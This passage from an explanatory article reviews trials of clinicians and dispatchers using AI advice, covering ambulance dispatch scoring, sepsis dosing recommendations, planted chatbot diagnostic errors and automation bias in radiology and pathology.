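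*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, called MADLAD, in which dispatchers did receive advice. It took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances between them. When several patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, a dispatcher has to choose who gets it. The trial included only adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens.

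The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if its confidence was low. In the rest, the software calculated the scores but hid them. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient seemed to need it most.

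The score combined four predictions: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, an urgent drive to hospital, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. The researchers weighted these 4:2:1:1. The model used 2,367 variables, most of them words in the nurses' notes or answers to questions in the centres' existing decision software.

The researchers judged each choice using the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature into a measure of how ill a patient is. A choice was correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score, as measured by the crew, was highest or tied for highest. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the advice and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, only about seven points below dispatchers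 without the advice.

This improvement is fragile. The team stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps can change whether the result is statistically significant. The trial also provides no direct evidence that anyone lived longer.

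The effect on dispatchers' behaviour is much clearer. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 54.0% of situations when the score was hidden and 80.9% when they could see the software's choice. The table shows this alongside the Copenhagen result. Its last row is a rough estimate that assumes advice never turned agreement into disagreement.

| | Copenhagen, true alerts only | Uppsala and Västmanland |
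|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher agreed with hidden advice | 90.5% | 54.0% |
| Dispatcher agreed with visible advice | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Share of disagreements that the advice removed | 27%, possibly by chance | 58% |

The Swedish dispatchers still overrode the advice in about 126 of 660 situations, and on balance this made their choices less accurate. They chose correctly in 68.3% of situations, but would have done so in 72.2% if they had always followed the advice (odds ratio 1.56 compared with the control group, 1.21 to 2.00). That difference is about 26 situations, which is how many more of the disagreements only the software got right than only the dispatcher did.

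The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and its definition of a correct decision is narrow. A nurse might have known about severe pain, for example, which the early warning score does not measure. The calculation also assumes that patients would have had the same vital signs if the ambulances had gone out in a different order. Still, dispatchers had instructions to exclude situations in which distance, bad weather or healthcare staff already at the scene should determine that order, so these common reasons for overriding software should not have applied.

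Dispatchers also made little use of the confidence colours. They followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones, although the software's choice was correct in 78.5% of the red situations and only 67.4% of the orange. This is some evidence against the theory that the Copenhagen alert failed because it gave no indication of confidence, since the Swedish dispatchers had one and it made little difference. If they had followed every red recommendation and kept their own decisions on the orange ones, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had followed all the recommendations.

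Dispatchers could have developed alert fatigue over a trial that ran for nearly four years. The odds that they would follow the advice fell by about 2% a month, but the decline was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.98 per month, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001). The trial does not rule out a real decline of that size, which would cut the odds by about a fifth in a year.

Some dispatchers seem to have wanted the advice. Spangler and colleagues discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher had repeated them before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the group without advice. They suspect that dispatchers tried again hoping to see the score. The advice also seems to have saved dispatchers time. The median delay between requesting a comparison and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without, though the researchers did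 not plan this analysis in advance.

The Swedish dispatchers were plausibly more receptive because they had asked for help with a decision they already had to make, and following the advice didn't require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared without being requested, was usually false and, if followed, meant sending more vehicles. The accuracy of the Swedish software can't explain the dispatchers' receptiveness. Its ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across the outcomes it predicted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trials also differed in their staff, software and patients, so this explanation needs a direct test. For example, one group of dispatchers could get an automatic alert and another a button that requests the same assessment.

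### Scripts and the right to depart from them

Dispatch centres were using software to guide call-takers long before either trial. The best-known product, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), supplies the questions word for word and converts the answers into a code for how urgent the response should be. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, contrasts it with the criteria-based systems common in Nordic and other European countries, where call-takers rely on their experience to conduct the interview. An MPDS dispatcher who thinks the recommended code is too low can override it and send a stronger response.

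Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, tested these overrides with a year of records from the London Ambulance Service. MPDS labels its more urgent calls Charlie, Delta and Echo, in rising order of urgency. Among calls that the software had coded Charlie, the researchers compared those that dispatchers had raised to Delta with those they had left unchanged, and they did the same for calls raised from Delta to Echo. If dispatchers can hear danger that the script misses, paramedics should have found more cardiac arrests and more patients in need of urgent transport among the upgraded calls. The study found no significant association between upgrading a call and either outcome.

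Clawson and colleagues conclude that automated call-taking is more accurate than dispatchers' own judgement. Angelo Salvucci, an emergency physician, agreed in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR Orders; 'Vertical' Response Times* (2007) and recommended that services monitor how closely their staff follow the protocol. Clawson's study suggests that these overrides added little. But it compared scripted calls only with other scripted calls, so it can't show that the script is accurate. Finding no significant association is also weaker evidence than showing that the two groups were equally ill.

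Clawson too had an interest in the answer, because he worked for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which authorise instruction in MPDS, and co-wrote the system's textbook, *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*, with Dernocoeur. Independent work is less favourable to scripts. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* reports that both MPDS and criteria-based systems have only moderate sensitivity and specificity for severe illness or injury.

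For cardiac arrest, the kind of protocol seems to matter less than whether staff follow it. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a comparison between Richmond in the United States, which used MPDS, and Oslo, which used a criteria-based system. The two centres recognised arrests about equally well, and both missed them mainly because gasping sounded like breathing. In Denmark, call-takers seldom used their criteria-based protocol. Recognition rose from 82% to 93% after a programme that trained them to apply it strictly to every call and added pop-up reminders.

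That gain is much bigger than the 2.6 points in the Copenhagen trial, and it came from far simpler software. But it was measured in a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. All 26 protocol studies in the review were observational, so there is no randomised evidence for scripts.

Dispatchers' scripts involve the same trade-off between missed arrests and false alarms as the AI alert. An American study found that asking about both consciousness and breathing would have identified 90% of arrests. Asking only about consciousness would have identified them all, but tripled the number of other patients who received a cardiac arrest response. Some services have instead tried to get better answers about breathing. One asked callers to count the patient's breaths aloud and hold the phone to the patient's mouth, and recognition of arrests rose from 72% to 81%. Others ask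 the caller to put a hand on the patient's abdomen and feel for movement.

NHS Pathways, the system that many English ambulance services use, can also mistake cardiac arrest for breathing difficulties. A study of 53,213 emergency calls about children found that NHS Pathways recognised cardiac arrest in under-16s about as well as MPDS. The arrests it missed were commonly coded as an unconscious patient with breathing difficulties. A call-taker can therefore follow every step and still reach the wrong code, because the script depends on what a frightened parent means by "breathing". A rule against overrides would make that error harder to correct, but the London results suggest that dispatchers allowed to override would not reliably correct it either.

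### The next trials

When Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature in June 2024, the Copenhagen study was still the only randomised trial of any method for improving recognition of cardiac arrest during emergency calls. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) is a plan for studying the safety of AI used for this purpose.

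Another trial is due in the Australian state of Victoria, where Ambulance Victoria and Monash University have developed their own alert. iTnews' *Victoria to run AI on triple zero calls to detect heart attacks* reported at the project's launch that the state would spend A$1.36 million and expected to save 185 more lives a year. In August 2021, Safer Care Victoria, a state agency, reported early results in which the model made an arrest more likely to be identified quickly. The Heart Foundation describes a randomised trial of the tool, led by Karen Smith. It says Victoria has more than 6,500 cardiac arrests a year and that call-takers have historically missed over 20% of them.

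The forecast of 185 lives looks optimistic. Missing a fifth of 6,500 arrests means missing 1,300. If the whole benefit came from these patients, about one in seven would have to survive who would otherwise have died, even if the alert caught every missed arrest and call-takers always acted on it. Recognising the other arrests faster could save some of the 185, but in Copenhagen the software recognised arrests 20 seconds before dispatchers did, and they gained almost nothing from it. The Victorian trial would be most informative if it included the arrests its software misses and recorded what call-takers did after every alert, true or false.

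## What do doctors do when AI recommends a dangerous dose?

An intensive care doctor may never learn whether a different drug dose would have been better. Researchers at Imperial College London have worked on this problem in sepsis treatment. They first built software that recommends doses, and later observed what doctors do when a recommendation is dangerous.

### Fluids and vasopressors

In severe sepsis, blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. The doctor can give intravenous fluid to add volume to the circulation, and a vasopressor, such as noradrenaline, to tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional routine. The doctor aims for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, gives fluid until it stops helping (usually at least 30 ml per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70 kg patient) and adds a vasopressor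 if the pressure is still too low. Over 40% of patients who reach that stage, called septic shock, die in hospital.

Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid can also damage them, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Nobody knows the best combination for a particular patient. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) notes that randomised trials have found no difference in deaths between different blood pressure targets. Treatments that improve a patient's blood pressure, urine output or oxygen level can also reduce long-term survival, so a dose that corrects these measurements may still be wrong.

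### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The same group had published its software, the AI Clinician, a year earlier in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). They looked for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at an American teaching hospital. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many examples which sequence of choices leads to the best result.

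The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. They then grouped similar steps into 750 patient states. In each state the program could choose among 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days later and a penalty if not. For every state, it estimated the expected reward of each treatment, taking into account the later states that treatment tended to lead to, and chose the treatment with the highest. Researchers call the full set of choices a policy.

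The group compared this policy with what doctors had done in 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have raised the time patients spent on a vasopressor from 17% to 30%. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher means better expected survival, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give roughly the recommended doses.

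This doesn't prove that the policy's doses were better. Doctors give unusual doses to patients with unusual problems, who may be more likely to die whatever the dose. And because no patient had been treated using the policy, the researchers had to estimate its score by giving extra weight to patients whose doctors had made the same choices. In a 2019 critique of the system, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher under this kind of estimate than the doctors' actual treatment.

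In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that the estimate for a no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They add that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a good answer to the charge that its policy favoured doing nothing, but the no-drug result still shows that the method can make a policy look better because its patients were healthier. Komorowski and colleagues call the AI Clinician a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

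The researchers had barred the software from recommending treatments that doctors almost never gave, but some of its recommendations were still unusual. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment less than 5% of the time. A doctor could not tell from rarity alone whether such a recommendation was an improvement or a mistake.

Some doses are dangerous by almost any standard, though. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards using expert opinion and the medical literature, including giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure and giving no vasopressor and hardly any fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these four choices at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points (2.2%). The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079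 (2.0%), and a version retrained with penalties for these choices at 18,929 (1.9%). Some of the doctors' choices may have been sensible, since a patient with a brain injury can need high blood pressure and the records leave out much of what a doctor sees. The original software was slightly safer than the doctors by this measure, but someone would still have needed to question about one in fifty of its recommendations.

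### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous doses. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors, about half with at least five years' experience in the specialty, did a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the nurse and gave only standard answers.

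The researchers invented the AI and wrote its recommendations themselves. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

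For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted a second opinion. The AI's recommendation then appeared, and the doctor could revise the prescription and again ask for a second opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question distinguishes doses the doctor merely dislikes from those the doctor considers a threat to the patient.

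| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion afterwards | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe. Even so, about 13 of the 76 dangerous doses would have gone through.

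The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 92% because it also counts cases in which a doctor did not stop an unsafe dose but asked for a senior opinion. This assumes that the senior doctor would probably have stopped the dose, which the experiment did not test. Doctors had also wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request did not always mean that they had noticed a problem. The abstract compares the 92% with a figure of 29% for safe advice, but the 29% excludes requests for a second opinion. Doctors wanted one after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the equivalent figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%.

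Requests for help were still a safeguard, because doctors made them more often after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than seniors (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses themselves (79% against 83%), but this difference was not significant. A junior on a night shift with no senior colleague available would lose much of that protection.

A doctor might refuse an absurd dose from the AI and still move part of the way towards it. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their own vasopressor prescription eight times as much as after safe advice. The unsafe doses were also much further from what the doctors had planned, and the share of that gap they moved, called the weight of advice, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. In one scenario where unsafe advice had a clear influence, that influence seemed to disappear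 among doctors who had not asked for help. This suggests that the doctors who moved furthest were often the ones who knew they were unsure.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, gave way and let an unsafe dose through. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The abstract describes this as persuading doctors to change their dose, but the argument was about whether to stop the machine. A colleague whom the junior doctors knew and relied on might have persuaded more of them.

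### Where the doctors looked

The 38 doctors wore gaze-tracking glasses, which produced usable recordings for 19 of them. After unsafe advice, their eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often than after safe advice, about 960 times compared with 700. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that doctors wanted to work out why the advice was unsafe.

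The doctors may not have needed to look at the chart again. They had just examined the patient and committed to a dose, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out, and the chart would have told them little more. If so, the doctor's own earlier assessment was the main safeguard. It might work less well on a ward where the recommendation is already on the screen when the doctor arrives.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the same recordings to study the four explanations shown together on the AI screen. One stated in words how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and another predicted how the dose would change the patient's short-term risk of death. A third listed the five pieces of patient data that mattered most to the recommendation, and the fourth listed the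 three past cases that most influenced the system's training.

An explanation drew an average of 94 glances when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference could be chance, and the researchers' calculation suggests that 19 doctors were too few to detect a real one. The recordings therefore don't show whether doctors turned to the explanations for help when the advice was unsafe.

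A more basic limitation is that the four explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nothing in them could help a doctor tell a sound dose from a dangerous one. The experiment could therefore show whether doctors consult explanations, but not whether a good explanation would help them catch a dangerous dose.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, though they gave the past cases only 1.4. For each of the four explanations, the ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at it. Surveys in which doctors say they want explanations are therefore poor evidence that explanations would change what they do.

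An earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases with doses from the AI Clinician and measured what they prescribed. Seeing the recommended dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice. When the software also listed the patient data behind its recommendation, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation had no detectable additional effect. Several doctors commented that the listed data did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a problem for software meant to find patterns that doctors have missed, because its real reasons may look implausible to them.

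In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a retrained version of the AI Clinician on patients chosen because the software departed from common practice. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the software and in their own decisions, but no more likely to agree with the software's recommendations. That added confidence could discourage a doctor from checking a wrong dose. None of these three experiments shows that an explanation helped a doctor catch an unsafe dose.

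### Easier than a real ward

The 83% probably overstates how many dangerous doses doctors would stop in practice. The researchers chose extreme doses because specialists disagree about moderate ones, and they acknowledge that this could inflate the result. A dose 50% too high is harder to spot than one ten times too high, and clinicians in other experiments have accepted subtler errors much more readily.

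The doctors in the eye-tracking study were also under no time pressure. They spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient and had nobody else to look after. On a real ward, intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the bedside nurse to adjust the dose. The nurse might then be the first person able to notice a bad recommendation, but the experiment did not test nurses.

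The doctors also had good reason to be suspicious. They knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and a third of its recommendations were dangerous. A hospital would quickly withdraw a product with that record. If a system had given sensible doses for months, doctors would probably check it less carefully, though the simulation can't show how much less.

In other ways the simulation was harder than real life. Doctors could not watch a patient respond to treatment over several hours or discuss the case with colleagues, which would give them more chances to catch a mistake. The lack of these safeguards might offset some of the simulation's advantages, but the safeguards would help most with errors that cause harm slowly.

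### The cost of stopping safe advice

The doctors' decisions to stop 29% of the safe recommendations were not necessarily mistakes, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a doctor could reasonably prefer another. In the eye-tracking study, the doctors' own first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 ml an hour, so even an AI that recommended exactly the average would have given a different dose from many of them.

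The rarer dangerous recommendations are, the more safe ones these cautious doctors will stop for each dangerous one, as with false alerts in dispatch. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are dangerous, which is roughly the AI Clinician's rate for the four hazards, and that doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, or about 17 safe ones for every dangerous one stopped.

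Whether this caution does more good than harm depends on how much better the machine's safe doses are than the doctor's. If a dangerous dose carried a 10% risk of death, the caution would save lives overall unless each rejected safe dose would have lowered the risk of death by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody has shown that software can produce a benefit that large with one hour's dose, so the caution looks justified for now. But if only one recommendation in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors would reject about 350 safe doses for each dangerous one they stopped. Their caution would then do more harm than good if each rejected safe dose would have lowered the risk of death by just 0.03 percentage points.

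In the eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues explain that they did not study whether doctors reject AI advice too often, because a doctor who rejects it falls back on standard care, which the researchers consider less dangerous, at least legally. This is reasonable while nobody knows whether the software improves on standard care. If a trial showed that it did, doctors who kept to standard care would be exposing patients to avoidable risk.

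Festor and colleagues call this difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The software's recommendations might produce better results on average but occasionally be bad, and the doctor would have no context for judging a particular one. Doctors who look for danger by comparing the software's dose with their own would tend to reject useful departures from normal practice along with harmful ones. When doctors' doses differed from the AI Clinician's, the doctors had usually given less vasopressor than it recommended, and a doctor could easily mistake the higher dose for an overdose.

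But doctors can also follow part of a recommendation and reject or delay the rest, as some of the 24 clinicians who thought aloud did. The researchers call this negotiating. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, report that some of their 228 critical care doctors improved on weak advice by adjusting it. Noradrenaline acts within minutes, so a doctor who doubts advice to raise the dose moderately can raise it part of the way and watch the monitor. The monitor will show whether the patient's blood pressure has improved, but not whether the patient is more likely to survive.

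## When do clinicians accept wrong advice?

The intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of the dangerous doses, but those doses were extreme. Clinicians accept wrong advice much more often when it looks plausible. In one recent experiment, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones.

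### Planted errors in written cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his co-workers tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch a chatbot's mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). Half were offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers expected trained doctors to be able to spot them.

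According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), doctors earned points in each case for up to three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their choice of the most likely diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

Doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for doctors with flawed advice. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's reported effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) after statistical adjustment for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily make one group slightly stronger. The adjustment probably means that the doctors with flawed advice would have scored about two points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. Adjustment also widens the gap in scores for the most likely diagnosis, from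 14.4 points to 18.3.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained no errors. If the flawed advice made no difference in those cases, a 14-point average gap means a gap of about 28 points in the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the gap among them would be about 40 points in the cases with errors.

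However, no group in the trial worked without AI, so part of that gap may be lost benefit rather than harm. Suppose that doctors would score 70% alone on the three cases, 85% with sound advice and 57% with flawed advice. Of the 28-point gap between sound and flawed advice, 15 points would be help that the doctors with flawed advice did not get, and only 13 would be harm. The trial therefore shows that doctors' answers depended heavily on whether the advice was right, but not how much worse they did with flawed advice than they would have done with none.

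An earlier trial suggests that sound advice may help doctors only a little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. If sound advice helped the doctors in Pakistan equally little, most of the gap there came from harm done by the wrong advice. But the doctors in the earlier trial had to write their own questions to the model and may have used it badly.

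Sánchez also points out that every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course. It did not make them immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group we can't tell how much it helped, if at all. The Lahore group has since tested prompts intended to reduce the problem, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

### Lower trust but frequent acceptance

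Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* that clinicians accept wrong advice only partly because they notice nothing odd about it. They recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors from a paid online panel and gave each 21 short invented cases, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They then found out whether it had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

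Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changes the rates only slightly, to 52% and 13%.

Trust ratings were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. The size of this drop explains much of why participants accepted advice they trusted less. In the researchers' statistical model, average trust for an easier case was about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0 for a wrong one. Four is the middle of the scale, so participants were roughly undecided about the wrong advice and accepted about half of it. Choudhury and colleagues caution that these averages don't show that anyone recognised an error and accepted the advice anyway.

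Participants still made the right decision 66% of the time, more often than if they had accepted all the advice (48%) or rejected all of it (52%).

After four correct recommendations, only 28 of the 68 participants accepted the fifth, which was wrong. That is below the average acceptance rate for wrong advice, so the early run of good advice does not seem to have made them less careful. Feedback did not make them steadily more suspicious either. Each participant saw one of two sets of cases, and trust fell over the session in one set but not in the other, although more than half of the advice in both was wrong.

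These results come from a small pilot study in which participants reported their own credentials. Diagnosis is not most nurses' main job, and no patients were at risk. The 50% is best read as a sign that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they hesitate, not as an estimate for a real clinic.

### Errors that emerge over many patients

Clinicians cannot detect some mistakes from any single case. For example, a system might label patients as likely or unlikely to benefit from a drug when the labels are unrelated to who benefits. Only the results of many treatments could expose that error.

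*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice wrong advice from an AI. Across two experiments, 223 doctors each treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

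In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
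| Share of "high sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' own treatment decisions made the AI's error harder to notice. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients and so saw more of them recover. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A doctor who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. A doctor could notice the error by comparing treated patients with different labels, who recovered equally often.

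Even that comparison is weak evidence for one doctor, who would have treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Chance alone would often separate the two groups' recovery rates by 14 points or more. Suppose a doctor starts 90% sure that the labels mark a real 20-point difference in recovery, roughly the difference these doctors ended up believing in. By a rough calculation, a typical set of results would be only 2.7 times as likely if the labels were meaningless as if the difference were real. The doctor should still be about 77% sure that the labels are right.

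Vinas and colleagues consider a similar defence, that their doctors may have been sensible to defer. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and work in a profession that teaches them to respect established classifications. The researchers reply that the recovery rates should at least have affected the doctors' final ratings. The defence is fairly convincing for the first experiment, because each doctor saw so few patients.

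It is less convincing for the second experiment, in which doctors rated a useless drug at 68 and 47. But the AI may not have caused all of that error. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were almost the same in both experiments, and close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in each. Many doctors seem to have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated patients did. People also make this mistake without AI advice. Neither experiment had a group without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels made the mistake worse, although they plainly led doctors to rate the drug differently for the two kinds of patient.

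Here too, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow the labels significantly more closely. Vinas and colleagues asked for this rating only in the first experiment, where it averaged 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

### Scans, slides and time pressure

Sánchez describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists also saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

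| Radiologists' experience | Correct category, right suggestion | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but when given one they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. As in the Pakistani trial, the table compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

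A smaller study in Sánchez's review does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. This is direct evidence of harm, although the readers were few and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. A cancer missed by the AI is also especially hard to notice, because there is no mark on the scan for the reader to check, as there would be with a false alarm.

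Clinicians deferred to machines long before the current generation of AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which, when software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from heart tracings, clinicians accepted the diagnosis a quarter of the time. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

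In an emergency, clinicians also have to judge advice quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of decisions, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

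This 7% is a share of all decisions, while the 50% in the nurse study is a share of the wrong recommendations only, so the two are not comparable. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and experts working alone would get 70% of those cases right. Wrong advice could then change at most 14% of all decisions from right to wrong. If it changed 7%, it misled the experts in half of the cases where it could have. A small share of all decisions can therefore reflect a high rate of deference to wrong advice.

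Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it moved the experts further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final answer as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The two carried nearly equal weight, and the AI's weight grew when time was short. For example, an expert might correctly estimate 30% tumour cells before seeing an AI estimate of 70%. If the AI's estimate counts for 40% of the final answer, the expert will say 46%, and if it counts for half, 50%. A count of errors would treat these two answers the same, although the second is further off. With a drug dose, the larger error could matter a great deal.

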